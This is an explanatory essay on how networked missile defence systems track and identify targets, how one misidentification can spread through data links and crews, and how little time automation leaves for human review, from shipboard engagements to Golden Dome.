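# Automation bias and the spread of misidentification in networked missile defence

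## How a missile defence network decides what to shoot

Missile defence means finding, tracking and destroying missiles in flight, and most systems that do this can also shoot down aircraft. In a networked defence, radars, command posts and launchers on many ships, vehicles and aircraft exchange data, so one crew can act on what another crew's radar detects. Two American systems appear often in the literature. Aegis is the radar, computer and missile system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot is a land-based system operated by the US Army. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites a count of at least 89 militaries that use air defence systems.

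A missile defence network can fail by letting a missile through or by shooting down an airliner or a friendly jet. The second failure happens when a person or a computer mistakes what an object is (a wrong classification) or whose it is (a wrong identification). Misidentification covers both mistakes. Human operators are there partly to catch them, often with only seconds to do so, but they may rely on the computer instead of checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

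### From echo to track

As an object climbs over a coastline and heads towards a group of warships, a ship's radar sends out pulses and picks up the echoes. The computer records a detection wherever an echo exceeds a set threshold. Bath (2002), in *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking*, calls detections anonymous because, to a first approximation, they look alike whatever object produced them. The computer therefore has to work out which detections came from the same object.

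It does this in a loop. It groups detections that seem to come from one object, estimates that object's position and velocity, and projects the estimate forward to the next radar look. The next detection then corrects the projection. In its simplest form the correction is

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

where K, the gain, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the computer moves towards the new measurement. Around each prediction lies a region of uncertainty, wide enough to contain the true position with, say, 99% confidence. A new detection becomes a candidate for the group when its own region overlaps that one. The product of all this is a track: the system's running record of one object, with its position, speed, course and a number.

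Echoes from land or weather can start a track where there is no aircraft, and a mountain can hide a real one. Two aircraft flying close together can cause a worse problem, which Bath calls a track swap. Suppose an operator has labelled track 1 friendly and track 2 hostile, and the computer then starts assigning each aircraft's detections to the other's track. The labels stay with the track numbers. A missile that the crew fires at track 2 flies to the friendly aircraft, and nobody fires at the hostile one because it now has the friendly label, even though both labels were right when the operator gave them. Designers can reduce swaps by requiring a closer match before the computer groups two detections, but if the requirement is too strict, one aircraft appears as two tracks. Crews may then fire two salvos of missiles at it, and operators learn to distrust the picture.

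### What it is and whose it is

Classification means deciding what kind of object a track is, and it depends heavily on how the object moves. A ballistic missile reaches speeds that no airliner does, but a cruise missile may fly at about the speed of a jet, so speed alone cannot distinguish those two. Altitude helps because many cruise missiles fly low, but aircraft also fly low when they are taking off or landing.

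Identification, deciding whose object it is, uses a wider mix of evidence. The edition of the US joint doctrine manual *JP 3-01* in use until April 2023 divides the methods into positive and procedural. Positive identification uses physical evidence, such as where the aircraft took off, what a pilot sees from alongside, or its reply to IFF. Procedural identification depends on whether the aircraft follows the rules. An aircraft that keeps to its assigned corridor, altitude, heading and time counts as friendly. One that breaks the rules may count as hostile, unless there is positive evidence that it isn't.

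IFF, short for identification friend or foe, uses a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. A friendly aircraft may fail to reply correctly because the pilot left the transponder off or set yesterday's code, or because the transponder is broken. The fault can also lie with the side sending the signal. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 US Navy training manual that warned crews of such faults and advised them to get aircraft close to the unknown contact. If time was short and no correct reply came, the manual said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Under that rule, crews would treat a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder as an enemy, because they could not tell its silence from an enemy's.

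The other clues can also be wrong for ordinary reasons. An aircraft heading straight for a ship may be following an airway that passes overhead. Corridors are an unreliable guide because damaged or diverted aircraft leave them and attackers can fly along them. When a controller elsewhere radios the position of a friendly aircraft, the crew may attach the report to a neighbouring track by mistake. *JP 3-01* also allows crews to extend one aircraft's identity to others flying in formation with it, which it calls "guilt by association".

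A logic tree, which US forces call the identification matrix, turns these clues into one label: friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Aegis and Patriot can both apply such rules without an operator. *JP 3-01* says that automatic identification saves work and time when the sky is crowded, but risks friendly fire (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces), attacks on civilians and "inadvertent protection for the enemy".

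### Ranking, permission and launch

Once the tracks are labelled, the computer ranks them by threat and proposes which to engage. The ranking is based on these labels without rechecking them, so any earlier mistake carries over. The next step is to choose a launcher. Commanders divide the airspace into zones and make one kind of weapon responsible for each, and on some networks the computers recommend which unit should fire. This step can also go wrong if two units fire at the same object or each leaves it to the other.

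*JP 3-01* distinguishes the authority to approve firing, which it calls engagement authority, from the authority to prepare an engagement by, for example, tracking the target. In the manual's example of how commanders may delegate engagement authority, the lowest-level firing units decide whether to fire on cruise missiles and drones, but a sector headquarters or higher normally decides whether to fire on enemy aircraft. A wrong classification can therefore change who makes the decision. If a crew mistakes an aircraft for a cruise missile, the decision drops to the people with the least time and the narrowest view, and the headquarters that would have had to approve a shot at an aircraft may never be consulted.

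Whether a unit may fire at a track depends as much on a standing order, the weapons control status, as on the track's label. Under "weapons tight", the normal setting, units may fire only at tracks identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. An unidentified aircraft that does not answer an IFF query is therefore a permitted target under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight". US forces generally pass this order by voice and text chat, not over the data links that carry the tracks, so a crew with current track data can still be following an out-of-date order.

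After launch, the crew has only limited room to correct a mistake. A "cease fire" order stops further shots but lets missiles already in flight continue to the target. "Hold fire", the emergency order, also requires the crew to stop missiles in flight, if technically possible.

### Finished identities and raw measurements

When one ship on a network detects an object, the other units see it too, and what they see depends on what the first ship sends.

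A data link is a radio network, such as Link 16, over which units exchange tracks, identities and orders. On an ordinary data link, each unit does its own tracking and sends out the result, such as the object's position, its course and whether it is hostile. The receiving crew often does not get the evidence behind that result, and its computer has to work out which of its own tracks the message refers to. *JP 3-01* says that units with different link equipment may not all see the same identity information. In 2002, Bath blamed the tactical data links of the day for "considerable confusion", including mismatched data and dangerous misidentifications.

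The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) shares data at an earlier stage. According to *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an article by staff of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which conceived the system, each unit sends its unfiltered radar measurements (range, bearing, elevation and sometimes Doppler shift) together with IFF replies. Every unit computes its own tracks from all the measurements, giving more weight to the more accurate sensors. This gives every ship nearly the same set of tracks and identities, called the shared air picture. When one radar loses an object behind a headland, the track continues on data from the others. A note to the 2018 reprint of Bath's article puts CEC on more than 140 Navy ships and aircraft and Marine Corps land units.

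Pooling raw measurements can reduce the risk of a track swap. An airborne early-warning radar looks at each object less often than a ship's fire-control radar, so on its own it must project each track further ahead, and the area where the object might be can grow large enough to include a neighbouring aircraft. Bath estimates that the chance of a swap can fall by a factor of ten or more if the computer matches the airborne radar's detections to a track that already contains the ship's more frequent ones. That holds only if the sensors are aligned. Bath concedes that if engineers cannot remove the misalignment between two radars, it can be better to let each build its own tracks and match those afterwards.

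CEC units share rules for identifying objects, however, rather than each deciding independently. An operator on one designated unit can enter a set of rules based on speed, position relative to borders and airways, and IFF replies. All the units apply them, so any rule, good or bad, affects every screen at once. The same 1995 article describes a ship using only another unit's data to fire a missile and guide it towards an object that the ship's own radars never detect. The process is "essentially transparent" to the firing crew, which is convenient, but they have no radar contact of their own to compare with the network's.

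### Who has to act to stop a shot

These systems usually have three modes. In manual mode, an operator assesses the threat. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies threatening tracks and prepares to fire, but a person must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its preset criteria unless a person stops it. An article on The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army, suggests that commanders might combine modes, using semi-automatic for aircraft in a busy sky and automatic for cruise missiles, which give less warning.

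These mode names describe how firing is controlled, but a separate process may identify the target. Kahn and colleagues explain that Aegis crews can switch on automatic identification separately from automatic firing. A person who approves each shot in semi-automatic mode may therefore be relying on an identification that no human has checked.

Command by negation is a similar arrangement between people. A subordinate announces or begins an action and carries on unless a superior says no. *JP 3-01* describes something close to it, called decentralised control, in which the higher headquarters watches and steps in only when it must, for instance to save a friendly aircraft. Under centralised control, the firing unit must ask permission to fire on each track. If a unit loses all communications, its commander decides alone within the standing rules. Because automatic mode and command by negation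 both treat silence as consent, they protect against a wrong shot only if somebody notices the error, believes it is one, and gets an objection through in time.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking. A crew that follows a very reliable aid when it makes a rare mistake has had bad luck, and the outcome alone does not prove bias.

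The bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. Kahn and colleagues give the Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 as their example, because in some of those shootdowns a person confirmed an engagement against a misidentified track. An omission error is failing to act because the automation raised no alert. An air defence crew would make this error if it ignored an incoming attacker that the computer had marked as friendly, which the US manual describes as "protection for the enemy". Such errors get less attention than friendly fire, perhaps because people blame the radar or the interceptor when a missile gets through and don't ask what the operator was looking at.

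Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of correct automated advice. The usual air defence example is the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correct information about the aircraft. The example fits only loosely, because they write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, and misreading a correct display under fire is not exactly rejecting it. The case does show that keeping operators sceptical of automation is not enough by itself to prevent misidentification.

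### Two claims about networks

One claim is that a network spreads one unit's mistake to all the others. A wrong label goes out over the data link, other crews receive it as fact, and each screen that repeats it makes it look better supported. The designers of CEC met a version of this problem early on. The 1995 article reports that a rate of false tracks that a single unit can tolerate is often too high for a network, so the designers added further processing to filter out false tracks.

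Another ship on the network can help correct a misidentification if it has its own evidence about the object and its crew has the time and standing to object. It may have a different angle, a working IFF set, or a clear view past the headland. The article on The Cove argues for a single integrated air picture as a way to corroborate one system's tracks with another's. Alexander (2018), in *Cooperative Engagement Capability*, a US Navy briefing, lists "consistent identification" among the system's benefits, but an identification can be consistent and still wrong, as when ten ships all show the same airliner as hostile.

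## How one wrong identification spreads through a network: the models

Ten ships that all show an airliner as hostile may each have their own evidence or share a single piece. Data fusion, the branch of engineering that combines reports from several sensors, offers a way to work out how strongly their agreement supports the identification.

### What a second report is worth

Suppose the odds that an unidentified object is hostile are 1 to 100 before anyone reports on it. A ship then reports it as hostile, and ships like this one make such reports ten times as often about hostile objects as about harmless ones. That factor of ten is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the two:

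new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The new odds are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. The object is much more likely to be a threat than before, but it is still probably harmless.

Suppose the same report reaches the deciding crew again through another ship, and the computer counts it as new. The computer multiplies the odds by ten again and gets 1 to 1, or 50%. A third arrival would give 10 to 1, or 91%, although nobody has looked at the object since the first report.

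Two independent reports of the same quality would also give 50%, and then 50% would be correct, so the crew can't detect the mistake by looking at the result. They need to know how likely a second hostile report was, given the first. A copy was certain to follow whether the object was hostile or harmless, so its correct multiplier is 1. For an independent report the multiplier is still 10. Independent here means that the errors are unrelated. Two good sensors will still usually agree, because both are right.

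Even a small chance that one report is a copy of another greatly weakens the evidence from two matching reports. Suppose each of two ships reports 50% of hostile objects as hostile, and 5% of harmless ones. If there is a one in ten chance that the second report is a copy, the probability that the object is hostile, given both reports, falls from 50% to 27.5%. If the chance is one in two, it falls to 12.5%. The drop is steep because independent sensors rarely both mistake the same harmless object for a hostile one, while a copy repeats every false report.

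### An identity arrives without its evidence

Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, which describes an Airbus system, notes that identities sent over Link 16 without the evidence behind them are often hard to compare when different systems work together.

A crew that receives only the word "hostile" cannot tell how strong the evidence behind it is, and that strength can vary a lot. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American defence research centre, works through an example with invented but usable figures. Hostile aircraft fail to answer IFF 90% of the time and friendly ones 40% of the time, so silence has a likelihood ratio of only 2.25. A visual sighting of a hostile aircraft has a ratio of 5. With starting odds of 1 to 100, silence alone raises the probability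 that an aircraft is hostile to about 2%, and silence plus a sighting raises it to about 10%.

The identity label also depends on the sender's assumptions. In the process Bodenmüller describes, the computer combines the evidence with the mix of forces expected in the area, then uses a table of penalties for wrong decisions to pick the identity with the lowest expected penalty. Operators need different tables for peace, for tension, and for an object that enters a ship's self-defence zone. A ship on high alert could therefore label an object hostile when a ship on lower alert, with the same evidence, would label it suspect.

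Bodenmüller prefers that units exchange likelihoods, which state how probable the source's declaration would be for each possible type of object. The receiver can then apply its own assumptions only once. This solves the problem of missing evidence but does not stop the same evidence from arriving twice.

### One report comes back by another route

Suppose ship A tells ship B and a command post that an aircraft is hostile, and B forwards the report to the post. The post now has two reports from one observation. If it then sends out its own, more confident identification, A's crew will see what looks like confirmation of their original guess.

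Engineers use the term "data incest" for counting the same information more than once as if it came from separate sources. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) traces it to units that don't know the layout of the network, and so can't tell that two messages started in the same place. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) gives the simplest loop, in which a unit's information returns to it along two separate paths and the unit counts it twice.

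Ralston noted that in air defence, an identity held on a command network may reflect earlier sightings or electronic queries, so it can be correlated with what a crew's own sensor shows. To keep his example simple, he assumed there was no such correlation. Suppose four sources all point to hostile: no IFF reply, a visual sighting, a radar method that recognises aircraft types, and the network. Multiplying his likelihood ratios for them (2.25 × 5 × 6 × 4) gives 270, which turns odds of 1 to 100 that the aircraft is hostile into a probability of 73%. If the network was only repeating the visual sighting, the correct figure is 40%.

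Bodenmüller's process also multiplies the likelihoods from a unit's own sensors by those from other units, which is correct only if their errors are independent. It warns the operator when two sources conflict, but a copy never conflicts with its original, so it triggers no warning. Another check, which compares the combined evidence with the expected mix of forces, is more likely to catch the problem. It might at least warn the operator that the evidence points strongly to something nobody expected to find there.

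Designers can prevent double counting by tagging every measurement with its origin, so that receivers can discard repeats. They can also allow only one path between any two units and have each unit subtract what it has already sent. But tags use bandwidth, and when there is only one path between units, a single failed relay cuts off part of the network.

### Two tracks merge or swap

The track swaps that Bath describes do more damage on a network, because more units have attached evidence to the track numbers. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), also from the Johns Hopkins laboratory, lists track swaps among the main difficulties of combining identity evidence, because after a gap in tracking or a close pass it is unclear which object the earlier evidence belongs to. Track numbers can cause the same problem without any radar error. A reused number added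 to the confusion before the 1988 airliner shootdown.

When a computer may have swapped the labels of two aircraft, confidence in both labels should fall. Suppose a friendly and a hostile aircraft cross paths, and there is a one in five chance that the computer has exchanged their labels. If both labels were nearly certain before, each should now have about an 80% probability of being correct. If the labels on the screen stay the same, the crew can't tell from them that the identifications have become less certain.

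New evidence about either aircraft then helps identify both. *Joint Identification of Multiple Tracked Targets* (Schaub, 2017) shows that the identities of several tracked objects depend on one another, so a computer that judges each track alone wastes information. Suppose the aircraft labelled friendly now answers IFF, and that a friendly aircraft is six times as likely as a hostile one to do so, as in Ralston's figures. The probability that its label is right rises from 80% to 96%. Since only one of the two is friendly, the probability that the other aircraft's hostile label is right also rises to 96%, although nobody has queried that aircraft. A false reply would make both labels worse in the same way.

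### Every unit has the same fault

Separate sensors can still fail together if they use the same software, databases or training data. Bodenmüller's account of AIS, the radio system with which ships broadcast their identity and position, contains an everyday example. A warship often has no intelligence database on board, so its computer takes the country code from the other vessel's number and looks up in a table whether that country is friendly. If the table has a wrong entry, every warship with that table will misidentify the vessel in the same way, even though each received the broadcast on its own aerial. Bodenmüller adds that AIS messages are easy to fake, and one fake broadcast can deceive every receiver in range.

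Learned classifiers (programs that learn to recognise objects from examples) can fail together too. If two ships use classifiers trained on the same examples, and none of those examples shows a particular kind of drone, both classifiers may well misidentify it in the same way. CEC's shared identification rules carry a similar risk.

Sometimes the common fault is in the aircraft. If its transponder is broken, five ships with working IFF sets can query it and all get no reply. A computer that treated the five silences as independent would multiply the odds by 2.25 five times, raising a starting probability of 1% to 37%. If the state of the transponder fully explains the silence, the correct figure is still about 2%, because the other four queries added no information.

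### Crews that copy other crews

People can also spread a wrong identification without any fault in the computers. Economists call this an information cascade, which begins when it makes sense for each person to ignore their own evidence and follow those who went before. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) sets out the basic model, which is easy to apply to a row of ships.

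In one model, an object is equally likely to be hostile or harmless. Each crew has one private clue, which is right with probability p. The crews announce their verdicts in turn, and later crews hear the verdicts but not the clues. The first crew follows its clue. The second does the same if its clue agrees with the first verdict, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If both announce "hostile", the third crew should say "hostile" whatever its own clue shows, because the two verdicts together outweigh one clue. The fourth crew therefore learns nothing new from the third verdict and is in the same position as the third crew, as is every crew after it.

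The probability that such a cascade settles on the right answer is

p(p + 1) / 2(1 − p + p²)

For clues that are right 70% of the time, this comes to 75%, so the error rate falls only from 30% to 25%, however many crews join the row. If eleven crews shared their clues and took a majority vote, they would be right 92% of the time, and with more crews the figure would approach 100%. The loss comes entirely from crews passing on verdicts without the evidence behind them, since no crew in the model is lazy or biased.

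Respect for the best-equipped crew can make this worse. If the first crew has slightly better evidence than the others, the second crew and all those after it defer to the first, so the whole group relies on one clue. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that junior judges in the ancient Sanhedrin voted before senior ones, and that some US Navy courts still use a similar order. They also find that a little overconfidence can help the group, because a crew that trusts its own clue too much reveals that clue to the others.

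Cascades are also fragile because the crews in them rely on little more than a single clue's worth of evidence. One new piece of public evidence can break a cascade. A pilot who flies alongside an airliner and reports its markings could change every crew's verdict, provided the crews hear what the pilot saw.

The model is much simpler than real air defence, where most objects are harmless, missing a missile and shooting down an airliner have different consequences, and crews may judge at the same time instead of one after another. Copying does not depend on human psychology. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that, under stated assumptions, language-model agents that learn from one another's actions also end up ignoring their own observations.

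### Covariance intersection and its price

Engineers often cannot tell how much two reports depend on each other. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, explain that once many units exchange processed estimates, it quickly becomes impossible to track which sensor supplied what. Covariance intersection combines such estimates without assuming they are independent. It applies to measured quantities such as position and speed.

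Each estimate comes with a variance, the square of its typical error. For a position along one line, the usual formula for independent estimates adds their precisions:

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead:

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

where w lies between 0 and 1, and the computer chooses it to keep the combined error small. If neither estimate understates its own error, the result won't either, however strongly the two depend on each other.

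Suppose two ships each locate an object to within about 100 metres. The formula for independent estimates gives a combined uncertainty of 71 metres. Covariance intersection gives 100 metres, so the second ship's estimate adds no precision. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses an equivalent example and treats the lack of added precision as correct, since the two estimates might be copies. If they are in fact independent, the method discards real information. *State Estimation* (2026) makes the same criticism, describing the method as pessimistic because it treats all the data as fully correlated.

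Covariance intersection loses less precision when the ships see the object from different angles. A radar might measure distance to within 10 metres but sideways position only to within 100. A second such radar at right angles to the first is accurate in the direction where the first is poor. Covariance intersection then gives about 14 metres in both directions. Treating the estimates as independent would give about 10, but 14 is still far better overall than either ship could manage alone. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method can guarantee a tighter bound for two estimates whose relation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, a tighter bound may exist.

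An identity has no variance in metres, so the method can't be applied to it directly. The nearest equivalent is a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities. *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) counts covariance intersection itself as one form of geometric averaging. For a choice between hostile and harmless, the rule becomes

combined odds = (first odds)ʷ × (second odds)¹⁻ʷ

If two units each put the odds at 1 to 10, the combined odds are 1 to 10 for every value of w, so evidence cannot be double counted in this case. But if the two units had independent evidence, the correct odds are 1 to 1, and the crew sees a probability of 9% instead of 50%.

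That kind of caution makes the crew search a larger area when it is applied to position, but when it is applied to identity it leaves a real missile looking harmless and makes an omission error more likely. There is also no agreed best rule. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander and El-Laham, 2022) reports that no method is universally accepted even for continuous quantities, which are the simpler case.

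The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) suggests that units should, where possible, exchange only what is new in each measurement (the difference between what they predicted and what they observed) and use covariance intersection when that isn't enough. It also recommends checking whether actual errors are larger than the computer estimates, because a persistent gap is a sign that some dependence has gone unnoticed.

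### Normal accidents and the reply

The best-known pessimistic account of such systems is *Normal Accidents* (1984) by the sociologist Charles Perrow, which grew out of his study of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Perrow argued that in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, serious accidents may be rare but are bound to happen eventually. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little chance to stop.

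Networked missile defence fits Perrow's description well. A track swap gives an aircraft the wrong label, the label moves the aircraft up the threat ranking, and the computer proposes an engagement, all within seconds. Perrow also warned that backups can add to the danger, because they create new connections through which a failure can spread.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied with what became high-reliability theory. They studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On the carriers, they found that crews trained constantly, several people checked the same thing, and whoever had the relevant knowledge was allowed to make the decision when events moved fast. Even junior sailors could halt a landing if they saw something wrong. The equivalent in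 an air defence crew would be a junior operator who notices that a supposedly attacking aircraft is climbing and has the authority to stop the shot.

How well this carries over depends largely on practice. Carrier crews land real aircraft many times a day and learn of mistakes at once. Most air defence crews seldom face a real attack, so a bad habit of identification could survive for years without anyone noticing. Perrow's theory also has a weakness, because it is easy to call a system complex and tightly coupled after it has failed. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found more close calls than he had expected from high-reliability theory, and judged Perrow's theory stronger.

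### How much independent sensors can help

There is still a case for a network, because combining independent evidence greatly reduces errors. Suppose each sensor misidentifies one object in ten. If three independent sensors decide by majority vote, the error rate falls to 2.8%. With five sensors it is 0.9%, and with seven it is 0.3%.

Combining different kinds of evidence also works well. Ralston quotes a typical spoken rule for opening fire: engage only if a visual sighting or radar recognition indicates hostile, and neither IFF nor the network indicates friend. Using invented figures and assuming independence, he finds that this rule labels 56% of hostile aircraft and 1.7% of friendly aircraft as hostile. Visual sighting alone would identify 50% of hostile aircraft but mislabel 10% of friendly ones, about six times as many as the combined rule.

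The rule loses much of its protective effect if the network's identification is not independent of the crew's own. If the network's "friend" is only a copy of the crew's IFF result, it can never correct IFF's failure to recognise a friendly aircraft, and the share of friendly aircraft that the rule marks as hostile rises from 1.7% to 5.8%.

The layout of the network also affects the error rate. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win (2008), in *Data Fusion Trees for Detection*, compare sensors that all report in parallel to one centre with sensors in a chain, where each adds its own observation and passes a summary to the next. The error rate falls exponentially as the number of sensors grows in the parallel layout, but more slowly in a chain, even if the observations are independent. However, *Bayesian Design of Tandem Networks for Distributed Detection With Multi-bit Sensor Decisions* (2014) cites a proof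 that, with only two decision makers, the best chain does at least as well as the best parallel layout.

Tay and colleagues also have a surprising result for networks whose designers cap the rate of false alarms and try to miss as few real targets as possible. Under certain conditions, a network with a limited number of relay stages can reduce misses almost as fast as one with direct links, even if each relay sends only a yes or a no. This can work if most units make their own observations and the designers choose each relay's threshold with the whole network in mind. The proof applies to very large numbers of independent sensors, though, and an air defence crew may have only three or four.

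Adding sensors also cannot remove errors caused by a fault they all share. If a software error makes every sensor misidentify the same 1% of objects, the seven-sensor vote gets 1.3% wrong instead of 0.3%, and more sensors with that software cannot bring the rate below 1%. Adding one sensor of a different kind may then reduce errors more than adding ten of the same kind.

### What decides between the two claims

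A network is more likely to catch errors, and less likely to spread them, when its reports would go wrong for different reasons and the people or computers combining them know which reports share a source. The number of units that agree doesn't show whether either condition holds. Ten ships sharing one radar track have only one observation, while two ships with different sensors and separate databases may have two.

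Independence also matters when reports disagree. Suppose the odds that an object is a threat are 1 to 10, and an independent sensor reports "harmless". If that report is ten times as likely when the object is harmless as when it is a threat, the odds fall back to 1 to 100. A relay of the first ship's report cannot lower the odds this way, because it can only repeat what that ship reported.

Designers can test whether two sensors err independently by recording how often both misidentify the same aircraft. If each sensor misidentifies 10% of harmless aircraft and their errors are independent, both should misidentify the same aircraft in about 1% of cases. If a trial finds that both are wrong in 8% of cases, they share some cause of error, and a crew that sees both report "hostile" should treat the second report as little more than a repeat of the first.

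## How much time is left for human review, and why false alarms are common

Checking whether two hostile reports come from the same source takes time, and a crew facing an incoming missile may have very little. Review time is the number of seconds a person has to check a track before the last useful moment to fire. It depends on a few distances and speeds, so it is easy to estimate.

### A worked example

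Suppose a missile is flying 10 metres above the sea towards a ship whose radar is 20 metres up. The radar first detects the missile at 30 km, roughly where it comes over the horizon. The missile flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and the ship has to stop it before it is within 5 km. The ship's interceptors average 900 metres per second.

The missile takes 83 seconds to fly from 30 km to 5 km. An interceptor takes about 6 seconds to reach the 5 km point, so it has to leave the ship within 78 seconds of the first detection. The computer needs 15 of those seconds to form a track and the launch system needs 10 to react, which leaves about 53 for review. The general formula is

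review time = (detection range − stopping range) / missile speed − stopping range / interceptor speed − tracking time − reaction time

If ten such tracks appear at once and the crew divide their time equally, they have about 5 seconds for each. They can read a label in that time, but they can hardly query IFF again, compare the track with the known airways and call another ship.

At 1,700 metres per second, about five times the speed of sound, the missile covers the same 25 km in under 15 seconds. The formula then gives minus 16 seconds for human review, so the ship fires too late even without a human in the decision. It needs to detect the missile earlier or react faster.

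| Change to the example | Review time at 300 m/s | Review time at 1,700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 53 s | none |
| Leave room for a second shot | 32 s | none |
| A distant sensor detects the missile at 100 km | 286 s | 25 s |
| Ask a headquarters for permission, taking 20 s | 33 s | none |

If a crew wants to wait and see whether the first interceptor missed before firing another, it has to fire the first one sooner. The 32 seconds in the table is based on the assumption that seeing a miss and firing again takes 10 seconds. Firing two interceptors together avoids the delay but uses up missiles faster, and if the target is really an airliner, the second interceptor makes it more likely that the airliner will be destroyed.

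Early warning from a distant sensor gives the crew far more extra time than anything else in the table, which is a strong argument for networks. For most of that extra time, though, the missile is still below the ship's horizon, so the crew can't check the track against their own radar. Against the faster missile, they have 25 seconds to review the track and must decide about a second before their own radar could first detect it.

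Getting permission from a headquarters takes time. A commander can save that time by delegating authority in advance, but this also removes from the decision the people most likely to object.

### Seventeen decisions before impact

The formula treats review as a single block of time, but an engagement involves many separate decisions. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) counted 17 decisions, from collecting data to authorising a second attack. They calculated the minutes available against each of three threats, allotted time to the 17 decisions, and ran each simulation 1,000 times.

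Against a slow drone, people had 58.65 minutes, or nearly three and a half minutes per decision. They made every decision and stopped the drone every time.

A much faster Chinese missile, the DF-21D, left the defence 9.72 minutes. The team first set the level of automation for each step by how risky a mistake would be. For example, the computer collected data without human help, but a person checked for friendly forces nearby and chose how to attack, with the computer only offering options. In all 1,000 runs, the missile arrived while the choice of attack was still under way. The team then increased the automation of six steps, and the defence won every run. Those six included the check for friendly forces and the choice of attack, the two steps that the team had rated riskiest to automate.

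The third threat, a hypersonic missile, left 1.51 minutes. When all 17 steps were fully automatic and took about 5 seconds each, the defence stopped the missile in 83.5% of runs.

The team did not time any real crews, so these percentages are not evidence about how they perform. They got the human figure by dividing the drone's flight time by 17, so the humans unsurprisingly finished in time. They also assumed a single threat, perfect detection and interceptors that never miss. Every target in the simulation was a real threat, so no run could end in a wrong shot.

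Automating the safer steps did not save enough time, so the team also had to automate the steps that guard against friendly fire. They had already let the computer classify the target and tell the operator afterwards, because they judged a false classification to be serious but unlikely.

### Interceptors in orbit

Interceptors in orbit would leave even less time to decide. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, that would include satellites able to hit an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) during its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines are burning.

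The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives timings for intercepting two North Korean ICBMs. Sensors would detect the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 about 45 seconds after launch, and the defence would need another 20 seconds to track it well enough to fire. For the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns faster, the figures are 30 and 15 seconds. On assumptions that favour the defence, an interceptor fired as soon as tracking allows has 220 seconds to reach the Hwasong-15 and 120 to reach the Hwasong-18.

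If a person takes 30 seconds to decide, the interceptor loses a quarter of its flight time against the Hwasong-18. It can then cover a much smaller area, because area shrinks with the square of distance, so the defence needs more interceptors in orbit. The physicists estimate the effect:

| Attack | Interceptors needed with no decision time | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
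| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

More decision time therefore costs more money. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system that broadly meets the president's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that the estimate includes 7,800 interceptor satellites at $22 million each. At that price, the 20,000 extra interceptors in the last row would cost about $440 billion, and they would need replacing roughly every five years.

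CBO's design probably leaves no time for a human decision. In a passage reprinted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, CBO lists how quickly interceptors can launch as one of the main factors in how many a defence needs, but it does not state the delay it assumed. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, infer from their own model that CBO assumed an interceptor would launch about 15 seconds after the missile. Detection, tracking and the decision would have to fit within those 15 seconds. They write that there would be "functionally no decision time", and that the system might attack peaceful space launches or small research rockets. A 15-second delay would also require a breakthrough in sensors, since the physicists do not expect even detection before 30 seconds.

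*Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, as saying in September that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more automation as the threat accelerates. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, argued more bluntly that defences must stop depending on decisions at human speed and use an automated network that can respond in milliseconds.

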